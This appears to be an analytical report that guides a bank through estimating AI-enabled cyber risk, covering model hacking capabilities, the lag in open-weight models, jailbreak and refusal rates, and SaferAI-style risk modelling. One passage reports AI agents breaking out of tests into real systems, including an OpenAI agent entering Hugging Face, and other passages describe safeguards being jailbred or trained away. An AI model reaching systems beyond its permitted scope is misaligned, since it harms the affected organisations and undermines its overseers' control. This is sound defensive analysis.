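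It remained unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, partly because no available benchmark was still hard enough to measure the gain. Epoch AI had to rely on reports from companies that had used the model. Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers but said it had not discovered any new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. However, a startup called AISLE claimed that small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws mattered. The bank should therefore count Anthropic's claim about exploitation as a success and its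 claim about finding flaws as unresolved.

By 20 May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that early fears of a wave of attacks looked exaggerated. But only selected partners had the model, so a month without such a wave was likely whether or not the fears were justified. No wave had appeared by late September either, although the Five Eyes agencies had warned in June that frontier AI could transform hacking within months.

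The rise that the NCSC reported on 24 November was real but different from what many people had feared. Martin said that AI agents running on software originally designed for security testing had attacked organizations in several sectors. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October. The NCSC found that the agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers without such tools, and cost little to run. They were also easy to detect. Because they exploited familiar weaknesses, standard security practices could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

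If these attacks count as the start of the transformation, the Five Eyes warning was roughly right about the timing. But the agencies never said what would count, so a critic could just as fairly say that the warning was wrong or that it is too early to judge.

The NCSC did better with a narrower forecast in the spring. According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organizations to prepare for a surge of urgent software updates as AI found more flaws. The record rate of fixes over the summer bore this out. Aldasoro and colleagues also found that the number of critical flaws made public rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026, though they cautioned that growth in the software industry and in the number of people looking for flaws also affects the count.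 The bank could have acted on the NCSC's forecast by giving its IT staff more time to install updates.

Evaluators have repeatedly underestimated how fast models would improve. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies an almost sixfold increase each year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since substantially exceeded even the faster trend. AISI was surprised again in December. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the models "blew through" the Zero Energy range the first time AISI tested them, and that AISI had expected it to hold for "a lot longer".

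Users' experience also goes out of date quickly. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that results depended heavily on how well people directed the models and checked their work. Less than seven months later, AISI found that two models could take over a hardened network with no human help. The Axios article may have been right about the models available in May, but by December the bank could no longer use it to argue that attackers would need experts.

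In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, showing that a model could reach a real company's systems without anyone directing it to. Until that summer, skeptics could argue that models succeeded only in simulations. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

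These incidents show that AI agents can break into real organizations, but not how often they would succeed. Developers reported the cases in which a model escaped, but nobody has published a count of the tests in which a model had the chance to escape and failed or did not try. The incidents also provide little evidence about criminals, because criminals did not run the tests.

So far, experts have tended to underestimate how quickly models would improve, while the most alarmed observers expected attackers to use the strongest models sooner than they did. The head of security can therefore doubt claims that a capability is years away, and ask for evidence from real incidents before accepting that a wave of attacks has begun. But this pattern comes from a handful of claims over about a year, and could change quickly if criminals got hold of a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

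### When high test scores don't help people

A claim can be true of a model and still mislead about what people can do with it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested whether leading models would help 153 people with little laboratory experience do laboratory work. The models were already outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

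Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that developers use to block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A reader who had seen only the models' test scores would probably have predicted a large advantage for the group with AI.

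AI may still have helped a little. On the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling. The trial makes a tenfold improvement very unlikely, but it does not show that the models were useless.

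Part of the explanation is that written tests don't measure manual skill or the ability to keep a long project on track. Participants also had trouble getting accurate answers from the models, which often gave incorrect information on one task. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it came to think it was helping less. An organization that has never used the strongest models should consider that it may likewise overestimate how much they would help criminals.

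The trial tested models from mid-2025, which were far weaker than those of December 2026, so it can't show how much today's models would help a beginner. Hacking also differs from laboratory work because a model can operate a computer by itself, as it did on Zero Energy, with no inexperienced human to slow it down. The gap between test scores and real results is therefore probably smaller for hacking than for biology, at least for models that can complete an attack alone.

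A claim about uplift can go further than the test result behind it. Suppose a developer reports that its model answers hacking questions better than most professionals, and a newspaper concludes that beginners can now attack banks. The head of security might put the chance of such a high score at 95% if the newspaper is right and 80% if it is wrong, because a model can know a great deal without making a beginner competent. The ratio of those chances is about 1.2, which would raise a 10% estimate that the newspaper is right to only about 12%. The ratio would be much higher for a trial in which beginners with the model broke into realistic networks far more often than beginners without it.

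## Judging when attackers will have the capability

Criminals can't download GPT-6.2 Astra, and it refuses most requests for help with hacking. The example bank therefore needs to judge when the attackers it faces will have the capabilities that leading models have now. Attackers could get them by misusing a model with safeguards, buying or stealing someone else's access, or running an open-weight model of similar ability.

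### Misusing a guarded model

Anyone with a payment card can open an account with a leading developer, and some attackers do. The person who broke into nine Mexican government agencies relied heavily on Claude Code, whose cheapest plan costs about $20 a month. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the models turned raw data from hundreds of servers into usable intelligence, work that would normally take a team of analysts, and tailored attacks to unfamiliar systems in hours instead of days or weeks.

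Anthropic studied 832 banned accounts, matched 13,873 actions by their users to a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and found AI in use at every stage of an attack. Users most often wanted help disabling security controls, followed by help with preparation, such as setting up phishing sites. They used AI less often once inside a network, but that use was growing.

The share of banned users who were medium- or high-risk rose from 33% to 56%, and Crisanto and colleagues think this shows that AI has made sophisticated attacks easier. But the share would also rise if Anthropic simply banned fewer lower-risk users. If it had banned 33 riskier users and 67 lower-risk ones in the first six months, then 33 and 26 in the second, the share would have risen to 56% with no increase in riskier users. The study also ended before Mythos Preview appeared, so it shows that attackers will use commercial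 models, but not what they could do with the latest ones.

### What a refusal rate measures

Refusals are one of developers' main defenses against this kind of misuse. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had a 91.5% refusal rate on a set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. This rate does not measure the share of attackers the model stops.

The percentage is per request, and one attacker can make many requests. If every request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915^10). The same figure could also mean that 8.5% of the jailbreaks in the set work every time and the rest never do. An attacker who knew a working one would then always succeed and could sell it to others.

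OpenAI also uses software that scans for misuse, and it looks for abusive accounts afterwards. Suppose each refused request carries a 10% chance that OpenAI closes the account. The chance that a persistent attacker gets a request through first is:

0.085 ÷ (0.085 + 0.915 × 0.10) ≈ 48%

If the chance of closure were 50%, the attacker would succeed only 16% of the time. How quickly a developer notices misuse can therefore matter as much as how often the model refuses. An attacker who wants the model to carry out a whole attack also has to keep it complying with requests for hours, so one answer is rarely enough.

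Attackers who give up on one model can try another. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic and were comparing a competitor's product with their own, so the bank should look for an independent test before relying on the size of that difference.

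### Stolen and resold access

People a developer has banned can still buy access from others. Martin reported that in November the NCSC named illegal resellers as one source of the models used in recent attacks, but there is little public evidence of how much access these resellers sell.

Resold access normally comes with the original account's safeguards, so it helps an attacker get round a ban, but the model will still refuse harmful requests. Accounts with fewer restrictions are more dangerous, because a criminal who took over the login of a Project Glasswing partner or an OpenAI-approved security professional might get a new capability months before other criminals. Developers know who holds these accounts and can watch them closely, so the bank should plan for the possibility of early access by this route, but not expect it.

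### Open-weight models and the access lag

Bans and monitoring do not work on a model that runs on the attacker's own computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people with a model's parameters can often undo the training that makes it refuse requests, and that the developer can't recall the copies. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. For open-weight models, the main uncertainty is therefore when one will be good enough to carry out an attack.

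AISI measures the lag by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as February's Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, a lag of four months. On the cyber ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. In July, AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It gave less weight to the ranges because it had fewer of them, and it thought its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models.

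Crisanto and colleagues also credit AISI with an estimate that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. But AISI put the model five months behind on the short tasks, and found that it did worse on The Last Ones than a model seven months older. The eight-month figure matches an estimate by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but that estimate covers five fields, including mathematics and natural science as well as hacking. CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 appeared to be only two months behind on the tests DeepSeek itself had reported, so an estimate of the lag can depend heavily on who chooses the tests.

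Newer estimates are similar. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored as high on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Open-weight models seem to lag less in general ability, where Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026.

The most recent test is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three new ranges. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

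The bank can now estimate when a capability will reach ordinary attackers:

date available = date first seen in a leading model + access lag

The table applies this to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical" on 1 September. The last column uses CAISI's longer lag as a slower case.

| Capability | First seen | With a lag of 4–7 months | With a lag of 8 months |
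|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's level | 7 April 2026 | 7 August to 7 November 2026 | 7 December 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra's level | 1 September 2026 | 1 January to 1 April 2027 | 1 May 2027 |

### Checking the April range

An open-weight model matched part of Mythos Preview's performance slightly before August. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts in July. The best closed models completed it in 6 or 7 of 10. Kimi K3 was also much worse at turning known flaws into attacks, achieving the most serious kind of attack on none of 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20.

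Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 by mid-August and, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, released the model's parameters after two weeks of safety evaluation with security partners. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

Barry's estimate does not quite agree with Fasano and colleagues, because six to seven months before mid-August is January or February, before the public knew about Mythos Preview. The index combines results from many tests, while Fasano and colleagues focused on building complete attacks, which may be a strength of GLM-5.3. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gives their view some support. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

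Kimi K3.1 Pro removes most of the remaining doubt. Mythos 5 is presumably at least as capable as Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model that matches Mythos 5 should also have the capability Mythos Preview had in April. That capability therefore became available between August and November, as predicted.

Other events that autumn are weaker evidence. The rise that the NCSC reported in November came from attacks that used familiar weaknesses, so attackers did not need a model as good as Mythos Preview. So many critical software flaws were announced in October that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this as a sign that the risks of AI were starting to materialize, but also guessed that defenders were working harder to find and repair flaws.

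The estimate for September's capability is less certain, because one successful prediction is a short track record and GPT-6 Astra may be harder to match than Mythos Preview was. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range, which suggests that open-weight models had not caught up with Astra by early December.

Developers could also lengthen the lag on purpose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the model's parameters. The model still matched Mythos 5, so the cut doesn't seem to have delayed attackers much. The lag could just as well get shorter, as it did between 2025 and 2026.

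### What an attack costs

Attackers also have to pay to run a capable model. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that an attack using about 100 million tokens would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. AISI's range runs of that length cost much less, at roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Caching probably explains much of the difference. A model on a long task rereads much of the same text at every step, and developers charge less for text they have recently processed. At the prices CAISI listed in May, 100 million tokens of input to DeepSeek V4 cost $174 if new and $1.45 if cached. The estimates by Aldasoro and colleagues may therefore be several times too high.

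A fair comparison between models also has to include the failed attempts:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

Suppose an attempt costs $7,500 with a strong model and $75 with a cheap one, the midpoints of the two estimates. If the strong model succeeds 60% of the time, as the newer Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones, each success costs $12,500. If the cheap model succeeds only 1% of the time, each success costs $7,500, which is still less than with the strong model.

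That comparison assumes failures have no other cost. On a monitored network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who then remove the attacker's foothold. The last row of the table assumes each failure loses a foothold worth $1,000.

| | Strong model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $7,500 | $75 |
| Chance of success | 60% | 1% |
| Cost per success if failures are free | $12,500 | $7,500 |
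| Cost per success if each failure loses a foothold | about $13,200 | $106,500 |

Good detection therefore hinders attackers much more when their model is unreliable than when it usually succeeds on the first attempt.

The success rate is often too uncertain to give an exact cost per success. Kimi K3 succeeded once in 10 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45% for its success rate, so the high end of the range for its cost per success could be more than a hundred times the low end. Comparisons are most reliable on tasks that both models always solve, because the cost per attempt is then also the cost per success. On such tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Lee's figure of roughly $1,000 per working Firefox attack is also a cost per success.

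A reported price can leave unclear whether it covers each run or each success. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the cost of AISI's latest tests as about $42 "per successful run" in one place and $42 "a run" in another. Three of ten networks were breached. If every run cost $42 and three in ten succeeded, each success would cost $140. Both amounts are too small for the head of security to add any delay for cost when estimating when attackers will have the capability.

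### Motives and other limits

A capable model does only part of a criminal's work. Crisanto and colleagues point out that attackers still have to select targets, obtain and keep access, and avoid detection. A ransomware gang must also negotiate with its victims, persuade them to pay and launder the money.

Suppose breaking in takes 40% of the time a gang spends on each victim. Even if AI cut that time to zero, the gang could handle only about 1.7 times as many victims (1 ÷ 0.6). AI can also speed up some of the other work, and in Mexico it helped the attacker identify valuable targets. But it can't do much to make a victim with good backups pay.

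The date also depends on which attackers the bank is concerned about. Intelligence services have money and experts, so they may match the leading models sooner than criminals. Individuals looking for notoriety may have to wait until someone builds an easy tool around an open-weight model. The example bank sets its date for organized criminals because they are its main concern.

These criminals may not adopt a new model as soon as they can. Aldasoro and colleagues describe a black market in stolen login details, unknown software flaws and ready-made hacking tools. A gang that can already buy a cheap way into its victims' networks has little reason to change its methods. The access lag therefore gives the earliest date for widespread use, but attacks may come months later.

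### The example bank's judgement

The head of security assumes that criminals already have April's capability, but still has to judge whether criminal groups that attack regional banks will have September's by early December 2027. They will have it if they can use a model that is as capable as GPT-6 Astra and lacks effective safeguards, even if they haven't used it against anyone.

The head of security considers three possible futures for open-weight models. All the percentages are invented.

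| Open-weight models | Chance of this future | Chance that criminals have the capability within 12 months | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lag stays at 4–8 months | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| The lag grows to 9–18 months | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Developers stop releasing their strongest models | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | | | 75% |

If the lag stays at 4–8 months, a suitable model should appear by May 2027, leaving criminals at least seven months to start using it before the December 2027 deadline. The estimate for this case is 95% rather than higher because a model could do well in tests but poorly in criminals' hands. If the lag grows and is equally likely to be any length from 9 to 18 months, there is about a 67% chance that it ends within the 15 months between September 2026 and the deadline. The head of security lowers this to 60% because criminals need time to set the model up.

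That leaves a 25% chance that open-weight models do not give criminals the capability in time. The head of security thinks that, in that case, there is a 20% chance that criminals would get it by misusing a guarded model or through stolen or resold access. This adds 5 percentage points and brings the total to 80%.

The NCSC's forecast provides a rough check. The NCSC considered it "likely" (55–75%) that open-weight models would match the latest models' hacking ability during 2027. The bank's 75% for open-weight models is at the top of that range, which seems reasonable because AISI has since found that the lag stayed the same after the spring's large jump in capability. If the head of security instead gave the unchanged lag a 40% chance and the longer lag a 50% chance, the final figure would be about 74%.

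## Turning the evidence into a risk estimate, worked for a bank

The head of security has now estimated what the strongest AI models can do and when criminals will have them, but the directors asked how much harm to expect. To answer them, the head of security needs a risk model that describes how an attack unfolds and assigns a number to each part. SaferAI, a research organization that studies how to manage AI risks, published one of the first such models in December 2025.

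### SaferAI's six steps

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a six-step method to estimate how much AI adds to the yearly damage from hacking.

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each stage of the attack, such as getting in or reaching other machines.
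3. Estimate a baseline, meaning the value of each part when attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose benchmarks to indicate how capable an AI model is. The study used Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which contains real flaws from programs that pay people to report them.
5. Ask experts how each part would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
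6. Combine the answers by simulation to get a range for the yearly damage.

Murray and colleagues worked with four cybersecurity experts to narrow the possible scenarios to nine. They graded attackers on a scale from the think tank RAND that runs from amateurs to the best units of the most capable states.

| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small and medium-sized firms, including regional banks | Phishing to redirect an invoice payment |
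| One to three criminals | Data-rich organizations, including regional banks | Bought login details, data theft and extortion |
| One to three criminals | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing to steal login details for resale |
| Criminal group of about ten | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies | Flooding a service with traffic |
| Criminal group of about ten | Small firm | Ransomware |
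| Criminal group of about ten | Large firm | Ransomware |
| Leading state-level hackers | Smaller power utility | Sabotage |
| Leading state-level hackers | Large power utility | Sabotage |
| Top unit of a leading state | Weapons manufacturer | Espionage |

In the baseline for ransomware against small firms, ten criminal groups worldwide carry out this exact type of attack, and each makes 200 attempts a year. An attempt must get through nine stages, including getting in (60% chance of success), running malicious code (50%) and disrupting the victim's systems (80%). Multiplying the most likely values for all nine stages gives a success rate of about 6%, or roughly 130 successful attacks a year.

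### What the experts estimated

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on that scenario, and nine accepted. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a confidence level. According to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

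The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of passing each stage, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the other quantities have no upper limit. They also disagreed about what holds criminals back. Some thought AI would bring in new ransomware groups, while others pointed out that joining an established one takes money and a reputation as well as skill. The well-known group LockBit had asked new members for a deposit of one bitcoin.

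To save time and money, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts and make the estimates for all nine scenarios. On the one scenario that human experts had also estimated, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated that a more capable model would help attackers less, which makes little sense when the more capable model can do everything the other can.

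In seven of the nine scenarios, AI models from late 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. No single part of the calculation accounted for the increase in every scenario, so AI seemed to raise both the number of attacks and their quality. A hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks raised the expected damage much further.

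In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the expected damage fell. The simulated experts thought that 2025 models might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. They also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the rare, very expensive outcomes and lowered the average. The fall may therefore be due more to how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty than to AI.

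The estimates in eight of the nine scenarios come only from simulated experts, although one human expert checked them for implausible values. SaferAI has not yet compared any of the results with real incidents. Murray and colleagues "do not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making" but think the results can help set priorities.

Models have also improved since the study. Its "state of the art" included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it tried, and an OpenAI coding agent that found 12.5% of the flaws in BountyBench. AISI estimated that Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. If that length has doubled every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, it would have reached around two hours by December 2026. The hypothetical model that solves both benchmarks is therefore probably a better guide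 to today's attackers than the study's "state of the art". SaferAI plans to add cyber ranges and incident records to its indicators.

The example bank should copy the structure of SaferAI's calculation and replace the numbers.

### Bayesian networks and FAIR

SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is something uncertain and each arrow shows that one node affects the probability of another. Suppose half of the phishing emails that reach the bank's staff are written with AI. Staff open 30% of those and 10% of the rest, so they open 20% overall. If the share written with AI rises to 90%, the share that staff open rises to 28%. An analyst can also use the network to work back from an effect to its likely cause. With the original figures, an email that someone opened has a 75% chance of having been written with AI (0.15 ÷ 0.20).

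In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues recommend these networks for deciding when the risk from an AI model becomes intolerable. They found that developers' thresholds mostly treat danger as yes or no and rely on vague words such as "meaningful". A network could instead combine test results, incident data and expert opinion, and update the risk estimate as new evidence arrives. They sketched a network for phishing but did not build a working version, and they expect finding the probabilities to take the most work.

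They prefer networks to Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random draws to show how uncertain inputs combine. Their reason is that simulation typically needs established historical data. The two can be used together, however, and SaferAI runs its simulations on a network filled with expert estimates. A spreadsheet is enough for a first estimate, and a network is most useful to a bank that wants to track how several causes interact.

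Many companies already use a method called Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which can be done in a spreadsheet. It defines risk as how often losses occur multiplied by how large they are. The frequency of losses depends on how often attackers act against the organization and how likely they are to overcome its defenses. Jackson and colleagues note that other researchers have combined FAIR with Bayesian networks.

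FAIR starts from one organization's losses and does not specify how a new AI model changes the inputs. SaferAI starts from AI models and attackers worldwide, and its stages help estimate those changes. A bank that already uses FAIR can keep FAIR's categories and divide the chance that an attacker overcomes the bank's defenses into SaferAI's stages.

FAIR's checklist of losses also helps the head of security estimate the cost of a breach. For a serious breach at the example bank, the estimate is $8 million, made up of $2 million for investigation and recovery, $2.5 million in business lost while systems are down, $1.5 million in fines and legal claims, and $2 million in business lost when customers leave.

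### A formula for one bank

SaferAI multiplies the number of attackers worldwide by the attempts each one makes. The bank needs only the attempts against itself:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that every stage succeeds × loss per breach

The head of security divides an attack into five stages and estimates the attacker's chance of passing each one after passing all the earlier ones. The baseline column draws on the bank's records for 2021–23, before criminals made much use of AI. The other column gives estimates for a year in which criminals have a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra without effective safeguards. The head of security thinks there is an 80% chance that this will happen by December 2027.

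| | Baseline | AI-equipped attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 20 |
| 1. Get a foothold | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2. Run hacking tools without antivirus software stopping them | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3. Take over an administrator's account | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4. Reach the payments system or the backups | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5. Cause serious harm before staff intervene | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.72% | 1.35% |
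| Breaches per year | 0.072 | 0.27 |
| Loss per breach | $8 million | $8 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $0.58 million | $2.16 million |

The number of attempts doubles because existing gangs could attack about 1.7 times as many victims if AI did the breaking in, and the head of security expects about a fifth more gangs. The first stage becomes easier because AI can write convincing emails and quickly find systems that the bank has not patched. AISI's test on Zero Energy covers the third stage most directly. The estimated chance at that stage rises only from 0.4 to 0.5, because the bank has people watching its network and not every gang will use the best model available. The head of security has no good evidence for changing the other stages, but faster attacks could leave staff less time to intervene. If that raised the chance at the last stage from 0.3 to 0.45, the expected loss would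 be $3.24 million.

AI therefore makes the bank's expected loss 3.75 times as large (2 × 1.5 × 1.25). Murray and colleagues divide such an increase among its causes by comparing the logarithms of the factors, because the logarithms of multiplied factors add up. By that measure, additional attempts account for 52% of the increase, the easier foothold for 31%, and the easier takeover of an administrator's account for 17%.

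The bank has to define an attack the same way when it counts attempts and when it estimates the success rate of each stage. Murray and colleagues cite a security company's count of 1,925 attacks per organization per week, or about 100,000 a year. Multiplying that by the bank's baseline success rate would give about 720 serious breaches a year. But the company's count presumably includes every automated scan and junk email, while the bank counts an attempt only when someone tries to exploit a particular weakness or trick a particular employee.

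The expected loss of $2.16 million a year is an average, not the loss in a typical year. If breaches occur independently at an average of 0.27 a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.27), or about 24%, compared with 7% in the baseline. Even with AI-equipped attackers, the bank would probably get through the year without a breach, but if it had one, it would lose far more than $2.16 million.

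### From single figures to ranges

The single figures don't show how little the bank knows about some of the inputs. The head of security therefore gives each input a range that has a 90% chance of containing the right value, and chooses the ranges so that their averages match the figures already in the table.

A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies them and records the answer. One draw might have 12 attempts, stage probabilities of 0.25, 0.6, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35, and a loss of $15 million per breach. That gives 0.16 breaches and an expected loss of $2.3 million. The computer repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the answers shows how uncertain the estimate is.

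The estimate depends on the shape of each range as well as its ends. Murray and colleagues used curves that keep probabilities between 0 and 1 and quantities from going negative. For simplicity, the head of security uses a lognormal curve for every input. It produces no negative values and has a long upper tail, which suits losses because a few breaches cost far more than the rest. It can produce probabilities above 1, but almost never does with these ranges.

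The simulation gives an average of about $2.16 million, as before, with a 90% range of $0.13 million to $7.7 million. Half of the results are below $1.0 million, and the long upper tail raises the average.

The last column below shows how much the result changes when each input moves from the bottom to the top of its range while the others stay at their averages.

| Input | 90% range | Expected yearly loss |
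|---|---|---|
| Loss per breach | $1.2–23 million | $0.3–6.2 million |
| Attempts per year | 6–45 | $0.6–4.9 million |
| Stage 1 (foothold) | 0.16–0.50 | $1.2–3.6 million |
| Stage 5 (harm before staff intervene) | 0.16–0.50 | $1.2–3.6 million |
| Stage 3 (administrator's account) | 0.35–0.68 | $1.5–2.9 million |
| Stage 4 (payments or backups) | 0.35–0.68 | $1.5–2.9 million |
| Stage 2 (running tools) | 0.49–0.73 | $1.8–2.6 million |

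The loss per breach accounts for more than half of the total uncertainty, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the number of attempts accounts for about a quarter. Another test of an AI model would mainly reduce the uncertainty in stage 3, which accounts for less than 3% of the total, so the head of security would learn more by spending a week with the finance department working out what a three-day outage would cost.

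That ranking depends on the ranges, so a bank with good records of past losses might find that the number of attempts matters most. The input that adds most to the uncertainty may also not be the one that AI changes most. The loss per breach is the same in both columns of the bank's estimate, so it explains none of the increase from AI.

An average is also a poor guide to the worst cases. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to judge rare disasters and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of losing more than a given amount. If one breach in ten would cost the bank more than $20 million, the chance of such a loss in a year with AI-equipped attackers is about 2.7% (0.27 × 0.1). The directors can weigh this risk against the bank's reserves and insurance.

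### False precision

The figure of $2.16 million is too precise, because the inputs barely justify one significant digit. The head of security can tell the directors that the bank should expect to lose "about $2 million a year on average, and perhaps as little as $100,000 or as much as $8 million". The usual red, amber or green rating would rely on the same guesses and make them harder to question.

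Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the real totals don't change, people will know to review the model. A prediction of a "significant" rise would be much harder to disprove.

In its summary, SaferAI compares its work to WASH-1400, a 1975 study that estimated the probability of accidents at American nuclear plants. Critics attacked the study's figures, and the regulator partly rejected them in 1979. But the study found that most of the risk came from seemingly minor failures, not from the catastrophic ones that worried regulators, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with minor failures. This shows that a rough model can direct attention to the right risks, though SaferAI chose a favorable example, and plenty of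 other early risk models were probably wrong.

In the discussion below SaferAI's summary, a critic argued that experts would do better to estimate the total damage directly, because they could then allow for anything the formula leaves out, such as a surge in attacks once criminals learn that a method is profitable. The critic also thought that agreement on narrow questions hides the real disagreement about how to combine the answers. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and may imagine different scenarios when asked about the total. It cited older research that supports breaking questions down but conceded that the findings might not apply to its models.

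The bank can do both with little effort. At the baseline of 0.072 breaches a year, 100 similar banks would have about seven serious breaches a year between them. Suppose a trade association knew of only two in a typical year before criminals used AI. If the bank's figure were right, there would be two or fewer in only about 2.5% of years, so the head of security should lower the baseline unless banks are hiding their breaches.

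### Dependent stages

Multiplying the stages is correct only if each probability is conditional on success at the earlier stages. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 50% chance of passing each of two stages, while the rest have a 10% chance. The average chance at each stage is 30%, and multiplying the two averages gives 9%, but 13% of attacks actually pass both stages. This is because the attackers who pass the first stage are mostly the skilled ones, so their average chance at the second is 43%, and 0.30 × 0.43 is about 0.13. Murray and colleagues avoided this mistake, as the bank did, by asking experts for the chance of passing each stage given success at the one before.

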